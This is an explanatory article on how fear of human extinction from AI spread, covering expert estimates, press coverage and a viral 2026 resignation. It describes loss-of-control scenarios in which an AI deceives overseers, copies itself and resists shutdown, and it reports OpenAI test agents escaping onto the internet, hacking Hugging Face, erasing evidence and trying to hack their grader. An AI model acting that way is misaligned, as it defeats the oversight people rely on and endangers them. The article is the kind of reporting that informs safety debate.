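# Public fear of human extinction from AI: how it spread and how governments answer it

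## What the extinction claim says and where it began

The extinction claim is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all humans. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed versions of it since the 1950s, but for most of that time few other people paid it much attention. That changed in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. President Trump responded publicly to the claim that same month.

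The extinction claim is mostly about AI that does not exist yet, usually superintelligence, which would exceed the best humans at nearly all mental work. People fear where the work of "frontier developers" could lead. These are the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### The two routes

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that experts mostly worry about two ways AI could cause human extinction: people could turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it.

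In the weapons route to extinction, the AI does exactly what its user wants. Few people have the skill to design a lethal virus or shut down a country's infrastructure, and that scarcity protects everyone else. An AI that supplies the skill to anyone who asks removes much of that protection.

Loss of control is harder to picture, because it doesn't require anyone to want a disaster. Someone gives a system a goal, and the system reaches it in a way its owners never intended. In CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on AI, gave the example of an AI that is asked to cut the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and may work out that the best method is to get rid of people. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google's AI division in 2026, imagined a business telling its AI to make as much money as possible, with a violent takeover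 as the result. The best-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, from 2003. As Steinberg retells it in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, an AI given the task of making paperclips ends up turning all matter on Earth into them, including people.

Switching off the AI in these stories might not work, because a system clever enough to pursue such a plan could also recognize that a shutdown would end it. It might deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and resist. Many researchers add recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better and better AI, faster than humans can follow. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, described a more gradual process in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In his account, people hand over power as they keep delegating decisions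 to AI, even about whom to kill in war.

The two routes share their last step, because even a rogue system would need some physical means of killing people. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton's list of such means includes engineered viruses, cyberattacks and causing chaos "just by talking to people".

Present AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited by Axios. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Some of this behaviour has already appeared in testing. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and some of them tried to erase the evidence.

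### What "10 per cent" means

People in the field call their subjective estimate of the danger their p(doom), where p stands for probability. According to L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, which relies on a 2023 New York Times article, a programmer in Boston apparently coined the term in 2009, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised it.

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two researchers who both put the probability of doom, or p(doom), at 20 per cent may have different futures in mind, and they may be assuming different things about what humans do first. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend), wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence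 without better alignment, he expects a permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die". His forecast applies only if that condition is met, whereas a single p(doom) figure also depends on how likely the condition is.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside an AI laboratory, a 10 per cent chance of extinction can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The speaker means something like "I don't expect it, but I can't rule it out". Most people know percentages from planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, where engineers and regulators have tests and accident records to calculate risk from, and where a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would be intolerable. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft carries that risk and that Boeing does not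 yet know how to remove it.

The speaker's job also makes the number seem more credible. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that lay people and journalists who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly complains that the figure sounds scientific and lends authority to the claim.

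Public alarm is still a fair response to a 10 per cent chance of extinction if that number deserves belief. If someone sincerely holds a 10 per cent degree of belief that about eight billion people will die, the expected loss is some 800 million lives, however vague the reasoning behind the belief. The mathematician Timothy Gowers similarly calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that lowering the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save, in expectation, more than eight million people. Experts disagree about whether the 10 per cent figure deserves belief.

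### What the experts think, and why

The spread of opinion is very wide. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, quotes a survey of AI researchers from December 2024 on the chance of extinction or "extreme disempowerment". A quarter of them put it at 1 per cent or less, the median answer was 10 per cent, and the top quarter ran from 25 per cent all the way to 100. Hanania's reading is that the field cannot agree on anything. Individual positions are just as scattered:

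| Who | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom", not further defined | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% (in 2025) | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk, entrepreneur | About 20% | "Doom", not further defined | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" (September 2026) | AI killing all humans within a decade | International Business Times |
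| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade | Los Angeles Times |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No figure; far less likely than nuclear holocaust | "Doom", not further defined | Axios |
| Andrew Ng, co-founder of Google's AI programme | Sees no plausible path | Human extinction | CBS News |

Yudkowsky does not give a percentage. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. They reason that machine ability can exceed the human level, and that a system able to rewrite itself will stop following the goals engineers specified in training. They also say engineers cannot check a system's goals, because they "grow" a neural network instead of designing it and so have no plan to inspect.

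Hinton makes a much looser argument, that nobody knows what will happen because nobody has ever made beings smarter than humans. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, worries most about systems that act on their own instead of just answering questions. He told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon".

Ng thinks the scenarios oddly assume that a tiny error would grow into a catastrophe while nobody tried to fix it for about a decade. He also argues that advanced AI would be one of the best defences against other threats, such as an asteroid, so faster progress lowers the total risk of extinction. (Ng invests in AI companies, and he suspects that alarming statements are good publicity for the firms that issue them.) His first point is strong if events move slowly enough for people to fix errors. Daniel Kokotajlo,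 who left OpenAI in protest and now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, denies that they will. He expects things to go "faster and faster and faster" once AI improves AI and people are no longer involved. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether there will be time to notice and correct mistakes.

Some experts don't clearly belong to either side of the debate. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023, yet he told Shapira, in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, that humans would have to be "incredible idiots" to let technology get that far out of control. He calls the outcome very unlikely but won't say it is impossible.

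Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the forecasts themselves. They reissued their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* in autumn 2026 because p(doom) was driving public debate more than ever. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no similar cases, and the usual substitutes (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, accidents with mass deaths) are not evidence of whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. The second is to deduce the odds from a reliable theory. This works in part for asteroid impacts, because an asteroid is a purely physical system, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which is no firmer when expressed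 as a number. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as an academic exercise but object to governments relying on it, because they think governments owe citizens a justification for burdensome rules, such as limits on the open release of AI models.

Hinton more or less agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about estimates of the probability of extinction, and has said that anyone who offers one is making a "wild guess". But he concludes that because anything is possible, people should be working very hard on what to do if a bad scenario arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an extinction risk, it may be too late. They answer that governments must still choose among speculative dangers, and that they don't spend much effort on some of them, such as alien invasion.

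### From Turing to 2014

The idea is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing, who laid much of the theoretical foundation of computing, supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He thought that once they existed, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*, though he did not say they would kill anyone.

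Nine years later Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, complained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that many people had "pooh-poohed" the danger. The mathematician I. J. Good then described the mechanism that most versions of the claim still rely on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good nevertheless opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper grew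 out of talks he gave to specialist audiences in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note of his reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

The online forums of around 2000 began with the same enthusiasm. A mailing list for "Singularitarians" opened in March 1999. Its founding notice, headed *LIST*, gave the members' aim as reaching the Singularity, the moment when superhuman intelligence arrives, "as fast as possible". Another list, SL4, opened in February 2000 to discuss superintelligent AI and existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. That July, Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its official purpose, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to *create* a "Friendly" self-improving AI. The community was small, and one participant recalls in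 *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the regulars moved on to a live chat channel. The work stayed close to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing humans through technology, until about 2013, when it began to move into the mainstream, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contributed to that move in 2014. The book is about what happens when machines become more intelligent than people, and whether they will save humanity or destroy it, according to ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). ABC was reporting on an August tweet in which Musk recommended the book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI perhaps the "biggest existential threat", compared building it to "summoning the demon"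 and asked for international regulation, as Kedmey reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014). In December the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI could end the human race, because humans evolve too slowly to compete with a machine that redesigns itself.

### Why the warnings of 2014 did not last

These remarks spread worldwide, and public attention then moved on. The coverage suggests some reasons, though it cannot prove them. Hawking gave his warning, reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, in reply to a question about his new speech system, which used the same prediction technology as a smartphone keyboard. Most readers knew AI in that form, which was hard to fear. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot, who thought full AI was some decades away and expected humans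 to stay in charge for "a decently long time".

Journalists and readers could also easily class the story with science fiction or earlier predictions of doom. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) explained the danger by referring to the "Terminator" films, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* acknowledged that it was easy to blame such comments on too much science fiction. Older readers had heard warnings about the end of the world before. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist recalls lifelong warnings about nuclear war, nuclear winter and climate change, and says they taught him to tell real danger from apocalyptic talk, though he adds that AI is starting to change his mind. In 2014, no AI system went on to do anything alarming that would have sent people back to Hawking's warning.

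A warning like Hawking's can change what people believe without changing what they think about from day to day. Somebody who read his words in December 2014 could honestly have told a pollster that AI worried them, and then not thought about it again for a year. The *level of concern* about a danger is the share of people who tell pollsters they are worried. *Salience* is how much the danger is on their minds, which shows in what they bring up unprompted or rank among their top issues. Willingness to act is a third measure, and any of them can change without the others. Gowers writes that until recently his "anxiety of choice" was climate change. Yet he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without sharing its founder's level of worry, because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. Steinberg, a Chicago newspaper columnist, has one neighbour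 who confided how frightened she is of AI and another who is storing freeze-dried food.

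## How researchers' warnings reached the news, 2023 to August 2026

Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning was a passing remark. From 2023, people who feared extinction by AI resigned from well-known companies, collected signatures or published a book, which gave reporters an event to write about as well as an opinion.

News outlets need an event to report. Many researchers had thought for years that AI might kill everyone, but an editor had no particular reason to print that on any given day until someone resigned or published an open letter. Warnings from insiders also make better stories, because most readers cannot check an argument about superintelligence but can see that somebody who helped to build the technology is now afraid of it. The reporter needs one sentence short enough for a headline, and the editor wants a conflict, such as an employee against an employer, or a chief executive who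 warns about his own product. Readers encourage this kind of coverage. Matthew Hutson, quoted in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, thinks people are "naturally inclined to engage more with threatening news".

### Spring 2023

The first big story was an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

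The letter is dated 22 March, but the story broke on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories and led with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who were famous but not AI researchers. Some signatories' employers spread the news further. Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, for example, published *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. By 31 March, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. Some of the early names were false, because somebody had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and pranksters had added people who never signed. The number of signatures eventually reached 31,810.

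The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. The signatories asked whether machines should flood the news with propaganda and take over all jobs, and whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The last of these worries persisted. *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* (Hurst, 2023), published by Euronews that September, introduced the institute as a body that thinks AI may pose an existential risk, and did not mention propaganda or jobs in its opening.

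Hurst had a reason to write that day because the six months were up. A demand with a deadline gives the press a second occasion to cover it, and the Future of Life Institute used this one to issue a press release on 21 September. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) claimed that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and pointed to the hearings and emergency meetings that followed. But the release of ChatGPT also came before those events, and two more warnings arrived within about two months of the letter, so it is hard to say how much of the conversation the institute started.

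Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter far too weak. In a Time magazine article published the same week, he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause would achieve very little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and he wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". If development continued, he wrote, "everyone will die, including children who did not choose this". The article was far more quotable than the letter, and it showed a conflict between people on the same side. When it came up at a White House press briefing, the press secretary laughed at the idea of extinction, according to a newsletter published a few months later by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Some people who shared Yudkowsky's fear worried that talk of airstrikes would damage their credibility.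 Others thought an extreme demand might make moderate ones easier to accept.

Yudkowsky had warned about AI for two decades from outside the industry, but Geoffrey Hinton had worked inside it. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times published an interview in which Hinton, then 75, said he had left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He had not signed the pause letter. Newspapers called him the "Godfather of AI", which gave readers a reason to take his warnings seriously. Fortune (2023) quoted him the same day as saying it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from misusing AI. Pakistan's Daily Times reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. It also reported that he denied leaving in order to criticise Google.

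Neither of those remarks is about extinction. The one about bad actors concerns the weapons route, but Hinton did not say there that they would kill everyone. He came closer to the extinction claim when he explained why he had changed his mind. He had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and he no longer did.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The Center reported signatories from more than two dozen countries and coverage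 by the New York Times, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC.

The organisers had kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble more than twice as long as the statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to "open up discussion". *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement online, said the aim was to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can hold in public without damaging their careers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report for Australia's ABC, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

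The May statement was also easier to sign because it was short and committed AI companies to nothing. No executive of a major AI company had backed the March letter, which called on those companies to stop work. Once executives had signed the May statement, reporters could write about the conflict between their warnings and their work. Vincent wrote that the biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". The press release went further than the statement. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war", while the signatories had said only that the two deserved similar priority.

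### Resignations, a book and a staff letter

The next warning to draw wide notice came a year later. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote in a public post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, a comparison of such warnings for Fortune. (Fortune's journalists used generative AI in researching the article, and an editor checked it. A view also means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen.)

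Leike had inside knowledge, an occasion to speak and a quotable sentence, and his quarrel with OpenAI was obvious. But the sentence was a complaint about how a company was run, and a reader could agree with all of it without thinking about extinction. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left the same month, after a dispute that began when the chief executive, Sam Altman, was briefly removed the previous November. Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw the whole affair as boardroom drama. He says that when Hinton resigned in 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and people were mostly astonished by AI, so Hinton's warning had no public anger at the industry to build on. In his account, these departures remained reference points for years but had nothing like the effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

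Two warnings in autumn 2025 came from outside the companies. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did not work for a frontier developer and had no resignation to announce, so the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave news outlets a reason to cover their warning. Unlike the title of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, this title is a quotable sentence that states the book's claim, so a presenter could pass on the claim just by naming the book on air.

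The Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* the same autumn. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This is a much larger demand than a six-month pause, and it has no fixed end date. The institute lists 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as for the 2023 letter. The comparison gives some indication of how many people were willing to sign, but signatures accumulate for as long as a page stays open, and they are a poor guide to how much attention the press paid.

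In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team and warned that "the world is in peril". By Lichtenberg's figures, his post had roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts after 48 hours. Leike's total was about six times as large, but Lichtenberg doesn't say over what period he counted it, so the real gap may be smaller. Sharma's warning seems to have reached fewer people, even though an insider resigning from a leading company with a dramatic statement looked at least as newsworthy as Leike's case. Those features help to explain how a warning gets into the news, but they are much less useful for predicting how many people will see it, which may depend on who shares it early and what else is happening that week.

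*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, was the last of the warnings before September. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Two OpenAI models had reportedly just escaped from a closed testing environment, so the signatories could cite a recent incident, whereas those of 2023 had mostly warned about future systems. Unlike Hinton, who felt in 2023 that he had to leave Google before he could speak freely, they signed while still employed.

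### How much of the coverage was about extinction

Extinction was a small part of the press coverage of AI, according to a count of articles that Nick Diakopoulos, who studies journalism at Northwestern University, helped to carry out. He had earlier told Freethink that the public was getting a "Hollywood-ification" of AI.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a study of English-language articles about AI that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers were able to download 42,853 of the articles they found, from 27 countries. They then used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 that reported some harm from AI, summarise the harms and sort them into categories. An article that mentioned several harms could count in more than one category.

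| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of self-worth | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, toxic speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | The end of the human race, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% |

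Existential risks came up in 7.2 per cent of the articles, some 1,180 in nearly three years, while seven times as many covered societal harms. The 7.2 per cent overstates coverage of extinction, because the category also includes wars and cyber conflicts that result from a loss of control.

The figures are rough. Two of the researchers had sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand, and GPT-4o's agreement with them scored only 0.60, where 1 is perfect. They therefore reported only the categories in which the model found at least 70 per cent of the cases they had found. They could download only about 26 per cent of the articles on their final list, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so newspapers that charge readers are probably under-represented. The period also includes most of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and a 34-month average would hide a burst of coverage in a single spring. Counting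 articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph near the back.

The same three researchers then studied six countries with a different set of categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). Of the American articles on AI harms, 20.0 per cent concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and 37.3 per cent concerned socioeconomic and environmental harms. The safety category also includes ordinary faults, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, so the 20.0 per cent does not mean that extinction received nearly three times as much coverage as in the larger study.

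In the second study, left-wing American outlets writing about the safety of AI systems tended to cover those ordinary faults, whereas right-wing outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction. In the 27-country sample, existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8 per cent from left-wing ones. The gap is modest, and right-wing outlets contributed only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles in the second study. Still, these results suggest that the extinction claim was not a left-wing cause in the press before 2025.

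Researchers who studied the tone of coverage instead of its topics disagree. Freethink cites an analysis of British coverage from early 2023, which found that headlines were often sensational and tended to dwell on warnings. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes coverage as generally positive and led by the industry. In the institute's own 2018 study of the British press, nearly 60 per cent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Some of the disagreement arises because the 2018 study predates ChatGPT and the pause letter, and some may come from comparing headlines with whole articles. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, which covers three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil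 from June 2020 to September 2023, reports more tension and uncertainty than hype, and a recurring sense that AI was inevitable.

### Whether the coverage helps the companies

Critics have complained since 2023 that stories about extinction are free advertising for AI companies, because they make the companies' products sound very powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant, who wrote that for somebody in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a political motive. He noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and speculated that its campaign might be connected with the AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had also asked for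 rules, and were then included in the discussions where officials wrote them.

This suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive signs a one-sentence warning and gives up nothing. It is less convincing for the other warnings. Hinton, Leike and Sharma gave up their jobs, and the employees who signed the July 2026 letter were asking the government to help slow down their own employers. The pause letter is a mixed case. Its backers wanted the leading laboratories to stop, so promoting those laboratories seems an unlikely motive. But Musk was soon reported to be backing a ChatGPT competitor of his own, and a pause would have given it time to catch up.

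A sincere warning can still help AI companies if reporters accept its premise without checking it. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, has criticized the press along these lines, and Nielsen (2024), who then directed the Reuters Institute, thinks the research shows she is largely right. He says coverage often takes claims about what AI can do, or might do in future, at face value. When the Future of Life Institute was accused of feeding hype, its staff replied that many leading scientists believe AI can match humans at almost any task. They conceded that they might be wrong, but said the consequences would be profound if they were not. This reply answers the charge of dishonesty better than it answers Nielsen's complaint that reporters don't test such claims.

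The other common objection is that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI already causes. Both organisations behind the 2023 statements denied that there was a trade-off. The Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and job losses among its concerns, and pointed to its support for European and American rules against them. The Center for AI Safety argued that some remedies address both kinds of harm. It endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a group better known for its work on present harms. One of these would make developers legally liable for the damage their systems do, whether it involves a copyright violation or a chemical weapon.

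Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, summarised in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, suggest that warnings of extinction do not distract readers from AI's present harms. The warnings could still displace other news, because a reporter covering an open letter has less time to cover a discriminatory mortgage algorithm. Wholesale displacement is unlikely, since Allaham and colleagues found that half the articles they counted were about societal harms and a third about legal ones. But their count cannot show what editors would have printed if nobody had warned of extinction. Environmental damage got only about a quarter as many articles as existential risk, even though data centres were already using electricity and water.

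## Why the warning of September 2026 spread so much further

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked at Anthropic for four months when he resigned on 8 September 2026. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* calls him a low-level employee. Yet within five days his resignation post had about 169 million views on X, about 28 times as many as the 2024 resignation post of Jan Leike, who was far more senior. In Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Noah Smith names five researchers who had quit AI companies since 2023 over similar fears, and says he isn't sure why Coxon's resignation drew so much attention.

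### What people wrote that week

Coxon posted seven messages on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, California time. (*What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) reproduces the first with the time 12:04 a.m. on 9 September, presumably from another time zone.) He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press told him in private that they were afraid.

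The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* summarises the rest of the thread, which is about why the companies carry on. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, in his view, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving models.

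Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance at over 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

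Hubinger's reply was among those that came "within minutes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported the reply by 7:33 a.m. GMT on Wednesday, or 12:33 a.m. in California.

Many people who repeated these statements changed them a little. Coxon had described what other people believe, with the end of the decade as the deadline, and gave no probability of his own. Hubinger did give one, but for the next ten years, to 2036. The blogger paddo (2026) merges the two in *I Agree With Jacob*, writing that Hubinger put extinction at over 10 per cent "this decade". The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes Coxon as alarmed by what he saw in three years at Anthropic, although he had spent most of that time at OpenAI. Hubinger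 also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. NDTV printed that part, but anyone who saw only his first two sentences would have missed it.

On Wednesday 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton responded to Hubinger's figure on the BBC programme Newsnight. He said it would be "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1 per cent, and that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked whether he had really just called 10 per cent not unreasonable. He said yes, and she said "Wow… oh my God". NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reproduces Newsnight's post on X, which opened with this exchange.

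Paul Christiano also spoke up on Wednesday, as he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He had long expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". By Thursday reporters were asking President Trump about extinction, and he said he had no such concerns (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

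### Counting the views

The post's view count rose fastest on the first night. Harding reports in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* that the post had 86 million views by Wednesday morning, half its total by Sunday.

| Date | Views of Coxon's first post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 9 September, morning | 86 million | Harding |
| Wednesday 9 September | Over 110 million | Axios |
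| Thursday 10 September | 142 million | Axios |
| Friday 11 September | Over 150 million | Los Angeles Times |
| Saturday 12 September | 167 million | Geudens |
| Sunday 13 September, morning | 169 million | paddo |

These numbers agree well with each other, but they don't measure how many people read the post, and one person can account for several views. The Associated Press story that Fortune published turned 100 million views into "100 million people", and Lichtenberg wrote of "over 100 million accounts", but the view count supports neither claim. At 167 million views the post had 783,000 likes and 162,000 reposts, or roughly one like per 200 views and one repost per 1,000. Some of the people who shared it were hostile to it. The comparison with Leike's post is more reliable than the raw total because X counted views for both, though fewer journalists directed readers to Leike's.

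### Amodei's essay

On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive joined in with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

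Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic commits to doing at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and they would need their governments' help to do so. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the danger from models that weak. He argues that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

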